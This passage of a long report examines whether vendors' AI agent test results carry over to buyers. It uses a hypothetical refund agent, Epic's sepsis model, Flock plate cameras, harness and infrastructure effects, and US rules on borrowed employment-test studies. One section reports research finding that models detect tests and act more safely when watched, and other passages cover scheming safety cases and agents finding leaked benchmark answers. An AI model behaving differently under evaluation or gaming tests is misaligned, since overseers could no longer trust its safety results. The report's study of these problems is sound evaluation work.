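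Buyers may not even be able to tell what was evaluated. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind wrote one to argue that a model was incapable of scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind's published paper didn't make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its memory, tools and guardrails.

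Reynolds illustrates the issue of covered tasks with an invented example in which an employment-law group in Ontario tests an AI research assistant on two kinds of request, 200 of each, and lawyers review every memo. After review, 1 of the 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable has a serious defect, compared with 18 of the 200 on how much notice an employee should get. A single vendor score for "employment law" would not have shown this difference. The retailer's "disputes" could likewise combine missing parcels, which the agent handles well, with worn clothes, which it doesn't. The way customers write can also change within a type of request, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural changes in users' prompts are associated with worse performance after release.

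It is hard to judge by eye how similar two environments are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that trivial changes to a benchmark's set-up can reverse a reported result, because small improvements to the prompt, the harness or the amount of text a model may process can raise scores substantially.

The staff who review an agent's work are part of its environment, and their effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose clerks at another shop catch 90% of the bad refunds they review. The retailer might apply that rate to the vendor's 0.5% and expect only 0.05% to get through. Reynolds shows that this kind of estimate can be wrong even when both figures are correct. In his example, reviewers catch 90% of the errors made by a group of legal AI systems. The weaker systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer notices, while the better ones mostly leave out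 an important case, which is much harder to spot. The 90% is correct as an average across the group but too high for the better systems, which are the ones a buyer would choose. Similarly, a poor shop agent might refund orders that never existed, while a good one is fooled only by stories plausible enough to fool the clerk too.

Failures can differ between settings in cost as well as in definition. If an agent makes five unauthorised refunds in 1,000 requests at both a kettle shop and a laptop shop, the failure rate is the same, but the kettle shop loses £150 at £30 each and the laptop shop loses £2,000 at £400 each. Failure is also harder to define where a shop doesn't follow its own rules. If its clerks have always paid loyal customers who return things a day late, the vendor's markers would count those payments as unauthorised. An agent that refused them would pass the vendor's test but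 annoy those customers.

Results against attackers are the hardest to carry over, because attackers don't behave like a random sample. Suppose the vendor's testers sent 1,000 deceptive messages and two worked, a success rate of 0.2%. A fraudster who finds one of those two can send it again from fifty accounts and post it on a forum. The retailer's risk then depends on how often that one message works, which may be nearly every time. Reweighting the test results can't correct for this, because fraudsters choose the mix of messages and send whatever makes them money. A high payment limit also gives them more reason to try. A result against attackers can carry over if the vendor reports how much effort, knowledge and access its testers had, and the retailer has reason to think its own attackers have no more, though it's hard for a shop on the open internet to be confident of that.

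### Rates, rankings and warnings

Few buyers will meet all five conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general. But buyers often don't need a rate. They can choose between two agents if they know which is better, and plan their safeguards if they know what can go wrong.

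Two agents can keep the same ranking in a new setting even if their success rates change a lot. If one agent does better than the other on every type of request, it also does better overall, whatever the mix of requests. If both agents lose five points because the retailer's database is out of date, the better one stays ahead.

When agents have different strengths, though, their ranking can depend on the mix of requests. Suppose a rival agent gets 97% of routine requests right, 88% of exceptions and 74% of disputes. On the vendor's mix it scores 94.5%, just below the first agent's 95.0%. On the retailer's mix it scores 86.5%, almost five points above the first agent, so a retailer that relied on the vendor's ranking would buy the agent that is less accurate on its own requests.

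Configuration can reverse a ranking too. In the small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout beat Claude under the plain prompt but lost to it when the prompt told the models to help users check the answer. Rankings seem especially unreliable when the test measures something other than the behaviour the buyer cares about. Reynolds cites work in which language models' ranking on questionnaires designed for people did not match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks.

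Warnings carry over most easily, because a warning only has to show that something can happen. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares ways of grading customer-service agents, using two areas of work and two models from one family. The paper says to expect its finding that a widely used way of grading can miss a serious kind of failure to hold elsewhere, but not its figures, including the rate at which agents acted too early. A retailer can act on that finding without knowing how often its own grader will miss such failures, for instance by having someone read a sample of the conversations the grader passed.

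Failures therefore carry over to other settings more reliably than clean results do. If the agent issued a refund without asking for confirmation even once, the retailer knows that it can do so. Finding no such refund in 10,000 cases is evidence that the failure was rare in that test, but doesn't rule it out.

Even a warning carries over only if the mechanism that caused the failure in the test is also present in the buyer's setting. If the retailer's payment tool rejects any refund that lacks a recorded confirmation, the warning about unconfirmed refunds no longer applies. The retailer should test that the tool rejects these refunds before relying on it.

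### Claims with conditions attached

A vendor can't test its agent in every customer's setting, but it can state what its result depends on and leave each buyer to check whether their own setting meets those conditions. Other industries have done this for years.

A company that makes chips for car brakes may sell them to a dozen carmakers and know little about the cars. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows the company to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". As Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains, the supplier doesn't have the car's safety goals, design or operating conditions, so it makes justified assumptions about them. It then derives the chip's safety requirements from those assumptions, and designs and checks the chip accordingly. It might assume that the chip never gets hotter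 than 125°C and that another part will cut the power when the chip signals a fault.

*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety document from the chip maker Microchip, requires the company that builds the chip into a larger system, such as a carmaker, to verify and fulfil every assumption of use. If the carmaker puts the chip next to the engine and it reaches 140°C, the supplier's safety claim may be correct but of no use to that carmaker.

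*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers tell customers what assumptions a safety claim rests on and what duties it places on them, tie the claim to an identified configuration, and publish test results that customers can use to judge what a hostile model might do. The paper's criticism of Google DeepMind's safety case shows why developers should state their assumptions. The safety case relied on assumptions about oversight, so a customer without that oversight couldn't reuse its argument.

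Buyers of ordinary business software already receive conditional claims, often without reading them. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data and systems. The auditor for Fragment's *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) examined a company whose software keeps financial ledgers for products that move money. The auditor concluded that Fragment's controls had worked between February and May 2025, provided that its customers and its hosting company, Amazon Web Services, had also applied the controls that Fragment assumed. The auditor didn't check those outside controls. The report gives customers four jobs:

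- manage who has access to the system, and remove people who should no longer have it
- report problems to Fragment
- understand and keep to the contract
- tell Fragment when the administrator's contact details change

The auditor's conclusion doesn't cover cases where a customer leaves a former employee's account open and that person uses it to move money. Fragment also hired nobody during the three months, so the auditor couldn't test whether it carries out background checks on new staff. The auditor says so in the report, while many AI vendors don't disclose which tasks they never tested.

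Not every service needs such conditions. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform on which the nonprofit runs its AI evaluations. METR lists no controls that users must supply, and only its own staff operate the platform. A refund agent is nearly the opposite case, because the retailer sets its permissions, policy, data and approvals.

Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, from an audit firm, sets out what a customer should do with each listed control. It should decide whether the control applies, compare it with what the customer already does, record the answer and plan a fix for any gap. The retailer could go through a conditional claim about its refund agent in the same way. The vendor might state that its rates for each type of request hold under these assumptions:

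| Vendor's assumption | What the retailer checks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer runs release 4.2 with the standard payment tool | The installed version and settings | Release 4.2, but with a £100 limit added |
| Returns appear in the order database within an hour | Warehouse scans against database times | Returns appear overnight |
| "Dispute" means that the courier contradicts the customer | A sample of requests that clerks filed as disputes | About half are only complaints |
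| A clerk spends at least a minute on each payment over £50 | Approval times over a week | Most approvals take eight seconds |

The retailer can ask the vendor how the agent handles a payment limit, recount its disputes and give its clerks more time. It can also either speed up the warehouse feed or keep the agent off returns until it has tested the agent with late data. Until it has done these things, the vendor's figures don't apply to it, even as an estimate.

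Vendors can also use conditions to escape blame. Fragment's requirement that customers understand and comply with their contract is too general to tell them much about security. An AI vendor could write that its results assume "appropriate human oversight" and then cite that phrase after every bad refund. A condition is useful if the buyer can observe whether it holds and the result would change if it didn't. If no customer's shop matches the vendor's conditions, the test doesn't show how the agent will perform for any of them. Buyers can't check some assumptions, such as whether the model's training data included the test cases, so the vendor has to supply evidence for those.

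## How far test results have carried over in practice

Hospitals faced the retailer's problem before anyone sold AI agents. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, sells software that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. A high score sets off an alarm. The software isn't an agent, because it takes no actions, but each hospital that bought it had figures from the vendor that were based on different patients from its own.

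### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect alarm would give 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's patients. Across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at the threshold the hospital used, the software raised an alarm for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12%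 of the alarms were right, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The software flagged just 183 patients whom doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time, or 7% of those with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital billing and timed their onset by when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The software had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh didn't think Epic had done its analysis wrongly, but Epic and the Michigan team defined a case of sepsis differently, so they didn't meet the condition that vendor and buyer agree on what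 counts as a failure.

Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning each hospital should do before using the software. It also said the threshold was low, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. The low threshold helps explain the false alarms, but the software could not have caught any of the cases it missed with a higher one. Raising the threshold also can't improve the area under the curve, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

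The definitions probably weren't the only cause, because results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside checks of the first version, from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic's best figure. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the software did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

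Results can also change over time at the same hospital. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, alarms jumped at 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A hospital that had carefully checked the software in 2019 would have needed to check it again a few months later.

### The second version

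Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune, or adjust using records of its own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The old version, running silently on the same patients, got between 0.65 and 0.84. The new one did better at every site:

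| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the vendor's figure held up. Michigan came in just below Epic's range, and two of the other three health systems beat it.

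The thresholds didn't carry over between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. At every site, most patients the software flagged didn't have sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours.

Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The 0.82 does not cover them, and a hospital with a slow laboratory could have even more such patients.

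All four health systems had fine-tuned the software first, so the study didn't test how it performs without fine-tuning. The software's accuracy may also have been lower than reported, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the version change, which makes it less likely that such orders inflated the accuracy by much.

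### What 71% of licence-plate alerts means

Flock's cameras, which it sells to police forces, read the licence plates of passing cars. Software compares each plate with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles and sends an alert if it finds a match. According to news reports in 2026, the cameras in Roseville, California, were wrong 71% of the time.

The Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts from Flock's license plate cameras about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies. The system had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and read it correctly in the other 416. The 71% is a share of alerts, so it leaves out the vast number of plates the cameras read without setting off an alert. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* (2026) reports that the system misread one driver's plate at least six times, taking a 9 for an 8, so the 1,011 misreads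 do not represent 1,011 different cars.

Flock advertises an accuracy above 96%, which is the share of single characters read correctly. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, from a research firm that advises businesses, treats the difference between 96% and 71% as the gap between a controlled test and real use, although the two figures measure different things. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, from a public-relations firm, calculates that if errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven characters right is 0.96⁷, or about 75%, so one plate in four would contain a mistake. Few of those mistakes match a wanted car, but wanted cars are also rare. Suppose one car in 1,000 is on the hotlist, and one in 400 of the rest matches it by mistake. A million cars would then produce about 1,000 correct alerts and 2,500 false ones, so 71% of the alerts would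 be wrong. These inputs are invented, but they show that both percentages can be true, for the same reason that the retailer's fraud alarm flagged mostly honest customers.

Another of Flock's figures is harder to reconcile with Roseville's. Flock claims that only nine in every million alerts "are flagged as being inaccurate", according to the trade magazine Security Management, which couldn't verify the claim. This is a share of alerts, like Roseville's 71%, so the rarity of wanted cars doesn't explain the difference. Flock's figure may be so low because it counts only the errors that someone flags. An officer who sees from the photo that the plate is wrong may drive on without reporting it, so the figure could mostly measure how often police report errors.

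Flock blames Roseville's unusual set-up. The city points its cameras only at the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces, and Flock says this makes them less accurate. Red Banyan adds that the cameras are an older model and sit higher and farther from the road than Flock recommends. The set-up could well be the main cause. If so, Roseville changed the conditions, for a good reason, and the vendor's result no longer applied. But Flock says only that it tested under "optimal deployment conditions", so Roseville could not work out from the figures how much accuracy it would lose.

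None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because officers there have to check the plate themselves. In Sherwood, Arkansas, a misread led police to hold a couple at gunpoint, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that an audit in Los Angeles found police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months. The cameras had mostly read those plates correctly, but the hotlists were out of date, so better cameras would have done very little there, though they would have helped in Roseville.

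### The same model in a different harness

Researchers can test AI agents by keeping the model fixed and changing one thing around it, which nobody did in Roseville. Most often, they swap the harness.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects such results for SWE-bench, a family of tests in which agents fix bugs in real software. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and changed nothing else. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used the retail tasks of τ-bench.

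| Model | Task | Difference between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 points (45.9% and 55.4%) |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Gemma 4 | Finding a fact in a long patient history | 28 points (49% and 77%) |
| Gemma 4 | Clinical calculations | 5 points (8% and 13%) |
| GPT-4o | τ-bench retail | Up to 27 points |

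The SWE-bench differences are several times larger than the two to four points that papers often present as real progress between models. The τ-bench result looks the most relevant to the retailer but is the weakest evidence, because each score rests on only 15 tasks. A 27-point difference is four tasks, and chance alone could move a score by about two tasks. The size of the difference is less convincing than the fact that all three models in that experiment did worst in the same harness.

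In the medical study, the harness and its fit with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from the model and chance differences between runs, so knowing the model still helped a good deal. No harness was best for every model and task, so a buyer can't pick one harness and expect it to be the best choice for any model.

Wang and colleagues also found that the harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer at all than in how good its answers were. For a refund agent, a missing answer would be less worrying than a bad one, because customers who get no answer write again. The researchers also built a simple harness in which they could switch single features on and off. One feature hid the tools behind a search function so that their descriptions wouldn't fill up the prompt, but in some cases it used more text or made the agent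 less accurate. A retailer that connects 40 tools to an agent tested with 15 may need a feature like this, and the vendor's score won't include its effect.

### Faster computers and leaked answers

The computers that run an agent's tools can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources, more than chance would explain.

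*Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the agents in fifth to thirteenth place were all within 5 points of each other. In 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents it compared, the difference was small enough to be noise. A six-point gain from renting bigger machines could therefore move a vendor up several places.

The people who run Terminal-Bench have since dealt with this by running the version 4.0 tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. That makes the comparison between agents fairer, but a buyer whose servers are slower than the ones in the test should still expect more jobs to run out of time.

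Scores can also be too high because an agent with the right tools can look up the answers. Many coding tests use old bugs from public projects, so the correct fixes are on the internet or in the project's history. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual with the history hidden and nearly all internet access blocked. The gap between the normal and stricter scores was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, but 9.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 Max and 7.5 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5.

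The stricter score is the better guide for a company with its own unfixed bugs, because those bugs have no published solutions. Looking things up isn't always cheating, since programmers do it all day. Cursor would rather use tests built from private code, where agents can keep their normal tools without finding the solution. In a refund test, an agent could similarly find the answer if the mock database contained a field showing the correct decision.

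### When the model notices the test

Apart from these differences, researchers have found that a model may detect that it is in a test and behave differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. This is similar to a restaurant being cleaner on the day of an inspection, although a model's behaviour can change without any plan to deceive.

Models sometimes write in their reasoning or answers that they seem to be in a test, but that alone doesn't show that the suspicion changes what they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites stronger evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Covert behaviour went up when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test in a model's reasoning, and went down when they introduced such thoughts. The awareness itself therefore affected the result, in a way that makes safety test results look too good.

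If a refund agent reacted in the same way, a vendor's 0.5% rate of unauthorised refunds would be lower than the rate in real use, because the agent would have followed the policy more carefully in the mock shop. The OpenAI and Apollo experiments studied covert behaviour, not refunds, so they don't show whether this effect would exist or how large it would be. Awareness of being tested seems less likely to affect how often an agent misreads a policy than how often it deliberately takes a shortcut.

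*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a way to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. The institute collected records of models working in real deployments and asked models to distinguish them from test records. The paper separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment around it. If real users bring the same tasks, a task that looks like a test will also look like one in real use, so the result can still carry over. For example, an agent that suspects a test whenever a customer tells an elaborate story about a stolen parcel will be just as suspicious of real customers who tell such stories. But if it suspects a test because the shop has only 500 customers and every order number starts with "TEST", that clue disappears once the agent starts work, and the result may not carry over.

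*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, surveys the evidence and argues that, unless developers do something about awareness, it undermines the conclusions that people draw from tests. It discusses three remedies:

- Make the test environment more like the real one.
- Keep information about tests out of the model's training data, so that it has less to recognise them by.
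- Suppress the model's awareness during the test.

Most buyers can use only the first remedy, since the other two generally need control over the model's training or internals. It is also useful for other reasons. Singapore AISI recommends that testers reach the system as its users do, copy its tools, filters and memory of past conversations, and keep the test setup separate from live systems. A copy of the retailer's order system with realistic names and dates would give the agent fewer clues and would also catch problems such as late warehouse data. The third remedy alters the model's reasoning, so the model tested is not quite the one the buyer will use.

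### Training for the test

A vendor can also raise a score by training the model on cases that resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older Claude models to see which improved behaviour in very different situations. Training on cases like those in one test of fictional dilemmas raised the score on that test but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

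Other training did carry over. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Whether a high score after training is suspicious therefore depends on what the training cases looked like, and a buyer can't tell that from the score.

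A vendor that sells a refund agent might train it to do well on the vendor's own test without any bad intent. If the agent fails on disputes, the vendor might write 2,000 practice disputes in the same style as the test and train the agent on them. The agent then scores higher, but it may have learned either how to judge a dispute or how this vendor's staff write them. Testing it on cases the vendor has never seen would help show which.

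### Results that held up

Some results are very stable, despite all these ways for a score to change. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* to find out which conclusions would hold if the tasks or harness changed. They used a reliability score that runs from 0, where a ranking is all noise, to 1, where it would be the same every time.

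Rankings of complete products, meaning one model in one fixed harness, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, so an agent that beat another on a benchmark would very probably beat it again on new tasks of the same kind. For the underlying models, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841, because a ranking of models also has to hold when the harness changes. The retailer is buying a complete product, so it has stronger evidence, as long as the vendor tested that product. A company that picks a model from a leaderboard and builds its own agent around it has much weaker evidence.

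More tasks of the same kind wouldn't have helped that company much. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few harnesses (most of the benchmarks whose design they list had only two). They project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine different benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A model that does well at coding, web browsing and customer service is a safer choice for a new kind of office work than one that has only done very well at coding.

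This is good evidence that benchmarks predict results on similar benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues add that this doesn't make a benchmark representative of real use. The second version of Epic's alarm is a better example of real use, because the patients were real and the researchers collected the data while the hospitals were using the alarm.

In both successes, the researchers tested the complete system on new cases of the same general kind as the old ones. Both results also concern ranking. Hardy and colleagues measured whether the better agent stays ahead, and the area under the curve measures whether the sicker patient gets the higher score. But the figures that depend on a particular place, such as the right alarm threshold or the share of alarms that are correct, differed by a factor of two or more between the four health systems.

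## Rules on when a buyer may rely on another party's tests

Employers had this problem long before AI. Suppose a publisher sells a test for office clerks, with a study showing that high scorers at an insurance company later did better work. A bank that wants to use the test has to decide whether to rely on that study or run its own. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and in 1978 US regulators set out when an employer may rely on someone else's study.

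### Real differences or statistical noise

In employment testing, validity usually means the correlation between people's test scores and how well they do the job. It is 0 if the scores don't predict job performance at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. By the 1960s psychologists had collected hundreds of validity studies, and the results varied widely even for the same kind of test in the same kind of job. Most psychologists concluded that validity was specific to each workplace. They thought something about the staff, the supervisors or the work made a test useful in one office and useless in another, so every employer needed its own study.

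Frank Schmidt and John Hunter offered another explanation in 1977. They argued that most of the variation was noise, because the studies were so small. The standard error of a correlation, which is roughly how far a study's result tends to land from the true value, is about

*(1 − ρ²) / √(N − 1)*

where *ρ* is the true correlation and *N* is the number of workers in the study. Suppose a test has a true validity of 0.25 at each of 100 firms, and each firm tries it on 70 workers. The standard error is about 0.11, so most of the results will fall between 0.03 and 0.47. About 45 of the firms will find no statistically significant link between scores and performance. They may decide that the test doesn't work for them, although it works equally well everywhere.

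Schmidt and Hunter's method, called validity generalisation, separates the noise from the real differences:

1. Collect the studies of one type of test in one type of job, and average their correlations. Say the average is 0.25.
2. Measure how much the results vary. If their standard deviation is 0.14, their variance is 0.14², or 0.0196.
3. Subtract the variance that chance alone would produce. With 70 workers per study that is about 0.0127, or 65% of the total.
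4. Take the square root of what remains (0.0069) to estimate how much true validity differs between workplaces. Here the standard deviation is about 0.08.
5. Find the level that 90% of workplaces should exceed, which is 0.25 − 1.28 × 0.08, or about 0.14. If a test with a validity of 0.14 is still worth using, a new employer can adopt it without a study of its own.

Schmidt and Hunter also corrected for two other flaws in the studies. Supervisors rate performance inconsistently, which makes a test look less predictive than it is. And an employer that hires only high scorers never sees how the low scorers would have done, which hides part of the link between scores and performance. With these corrections, they estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51 in a well-known 1998 summary.

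Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens lowered that figure to 0.31 in 2022. Earlier researchers had corrected many of the studies as if a lot of low scorers were missing. Few were, because these studies tested existing employees, whom the firms usually hadn't chosen by that test. The tests account for a share of the variation in job performance equal to the square of the correlation, so that share fell from about 26% to about 10%. Other psychologists, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, dispute the revision and think studies of existing employees do need a correction.

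If Sackett and colleagues are right, researchers took a correction that suited one kind of study and applied it to another, where it didn't hold. Their revision mostly concerns how well the tests predict, and doesn't revive the idea that every workplace is unique, though some methods do vary between workplaces. They estimate that structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 between settings, so an employer could reasonably expect anything from about 0.2 to 0.65.

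The argument about noise applies directly to a shop buying a refund agent. Suppose 20 shops each check 200 cases, and the true rate of unauthorised refunds is 0.5% at all of them. About seven shops will find none, and one or two will find three or more, an observed rate of at least 1.5%. A shop that finds three has a reason to check more cases, but it hasn't yet shown that the vendor's result is wrong for its own use.

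The argument needs results from many workplaces, though, and an AI vendor often has just its own test. Chance also can't explain every difference. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis alarm needed very different thresholds, and they had far too many patients for chance to be the reason.

### When an employer may borrow a study

Four US agencies adopted the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) a year after Schmidt and Hunter's paper. The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces US law on discrimination at work. The guidelines call for evidence of validity only where a hiring method has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects one race, sex or ethnic group at a much lower rate than another. The agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

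An employer in that position may rely on a study by another employer or by the test's publisher if it meets three conditions:

- The study clearly shows that the test is valid, by the guidelines' technical standards.
- Workers in both places perform "substantially the same major work behaviors", and a job analysis of each job shows this.
- The study examined whether the test is fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market. There is an exception for employers that can't feasibly study this themselves.

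Even then, the employer can't use the study if other differences between the workplaces are likely to affect validity significantly. It has to run its own study or justify the test in some other way.

The guidelines allow a firm to rely on another firm's study, but it must show that the jobs are similar. The bank can't just point out that both firms employ "clerks". If the insurance clerks mostly type up claims and the bank's clerks mostly calm down angry customers, the study is of little use to the bank. In a 1981 paper, Schmidt, Hunter and Kenneth Pearlman called task differences a "red herring", because they found that ability tests predicted performance about equally well across jobs with quite different tasks. But they studied people, who bring the same general abilities to many tasks. There's less reason to expect the same result for an AI agent, whose scores can change by ten points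 or more when only the harness changes.

The guidelines are blunt about marketing. An employer may not treat any of these as a substitute for evidence of validity:

- the name of the test or its descriptive labels
- the reputation of the test, its author or its publisher
- promotional literature of any kind
- figures on how many organisations use it
- testimonials and credentials from sellers, users or consultants

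Most of these describe a product's sales or marketing, and a bad test can still sell well. Much of what the GovAI Coalition's vendors wrote in their FactSheets would fail this standard. Even when a vendor gave an accuracy figure, a buyer couldn't check any of the three conditions without the study behind it.

The user of a test remains responsible for complying with the guidelines, whoever did the study. The EEOC tells employers to check, before they buy a test, that the publisher has the necessary evidence and will provide it if needed. This is sensible advice for software buyers too, since a vendor has much less reason to look for its test records after a dispute has begun.

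Validity also depends on how the employer uses the scores. Evidence that supports a pass mark may not support ranking candidates. Likewise, a refund vendor might show that its agent's confidence scores are good enough for picking out doubtful cases to send to a clerk. That wouldn't show that the retailer can use the same scores to pay the other refunds without review.

### The guidelines' uncertain future

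The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the US Justice Department published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion its Office of Legal Counsel wrote at the EEOC chair's request. Title VII is the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The opinion concludes that the guidelines' validation requirements are unlawful, partly because they push employers towards decisions based on race. It also objects to the burden on employers, who by its count must document 34 "essential" items for a study linking scores to performance.

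The Office of Legal Counsel's view is that aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and that an employer can be liable only for an irrational or arbitrary practice with no plausible link to the work. On that view, an employer would hardly need a validity study, whether its own or another party's.

The opinion didn't repeal anything by itself. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires job-related methods based on sound job analysis. In July the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the guidelines from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The EEOC listed the record-keeping requirements separately, as a proposal open to public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposed rescission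 had gone to the White House for review.

Rescinding the guidelines would leave Title VII in place. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, and an employer would still have to show that a challenged test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records, because courts may still use the guidelines' principles to judge that defence. The EEOC never had the power to make the guidelines binding, because its authority to issue legislative regulations under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026).

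### Bias audits with other employers' data

New York City's Local Law 144 is more mechanical. An employer can't use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, or its rate of above-median scores, by the highest group's rate to get the group's impact ratio.

The city's rules, which it began to enforce in July 2023, let an auditor pool past data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough past data for a meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from.

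This solves the problem that a first-time user has no data to contribute. Requiring users to contribute data later is also good, but the rule sets no minimum share, and a pooled result can hide a bad result at one employer. Suppose ten employers each contribute data on 500 men and 500 women. At nine of them, the tool selects 20% of the men and 19% of the women. At the tenth, it selects 20% of the men and only 10% of the women.

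| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine employers | 900 of 4,500 | 855 of 4,500 | 0.95 |
| Tenth employer | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.50 |
| Pooled audit | 1,000 of 5,000 | 905 of 5,000 | 0.91 |

The tenth employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.91, well above four-fifths, even though the tool selects women there at half the rate of men. The audit included that employer's data, but combining them with data from the nine others hid the disparity. An auditor could reveal it by reporting each employer's ratio as well as the pooled one.

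The law also doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool that scores badly. And it requires testing only for bias, so a tool that picked candidates at random could pass with an excellent ratio without helping the employer identify who can do the job.

### What US bank regulators ask of buyers

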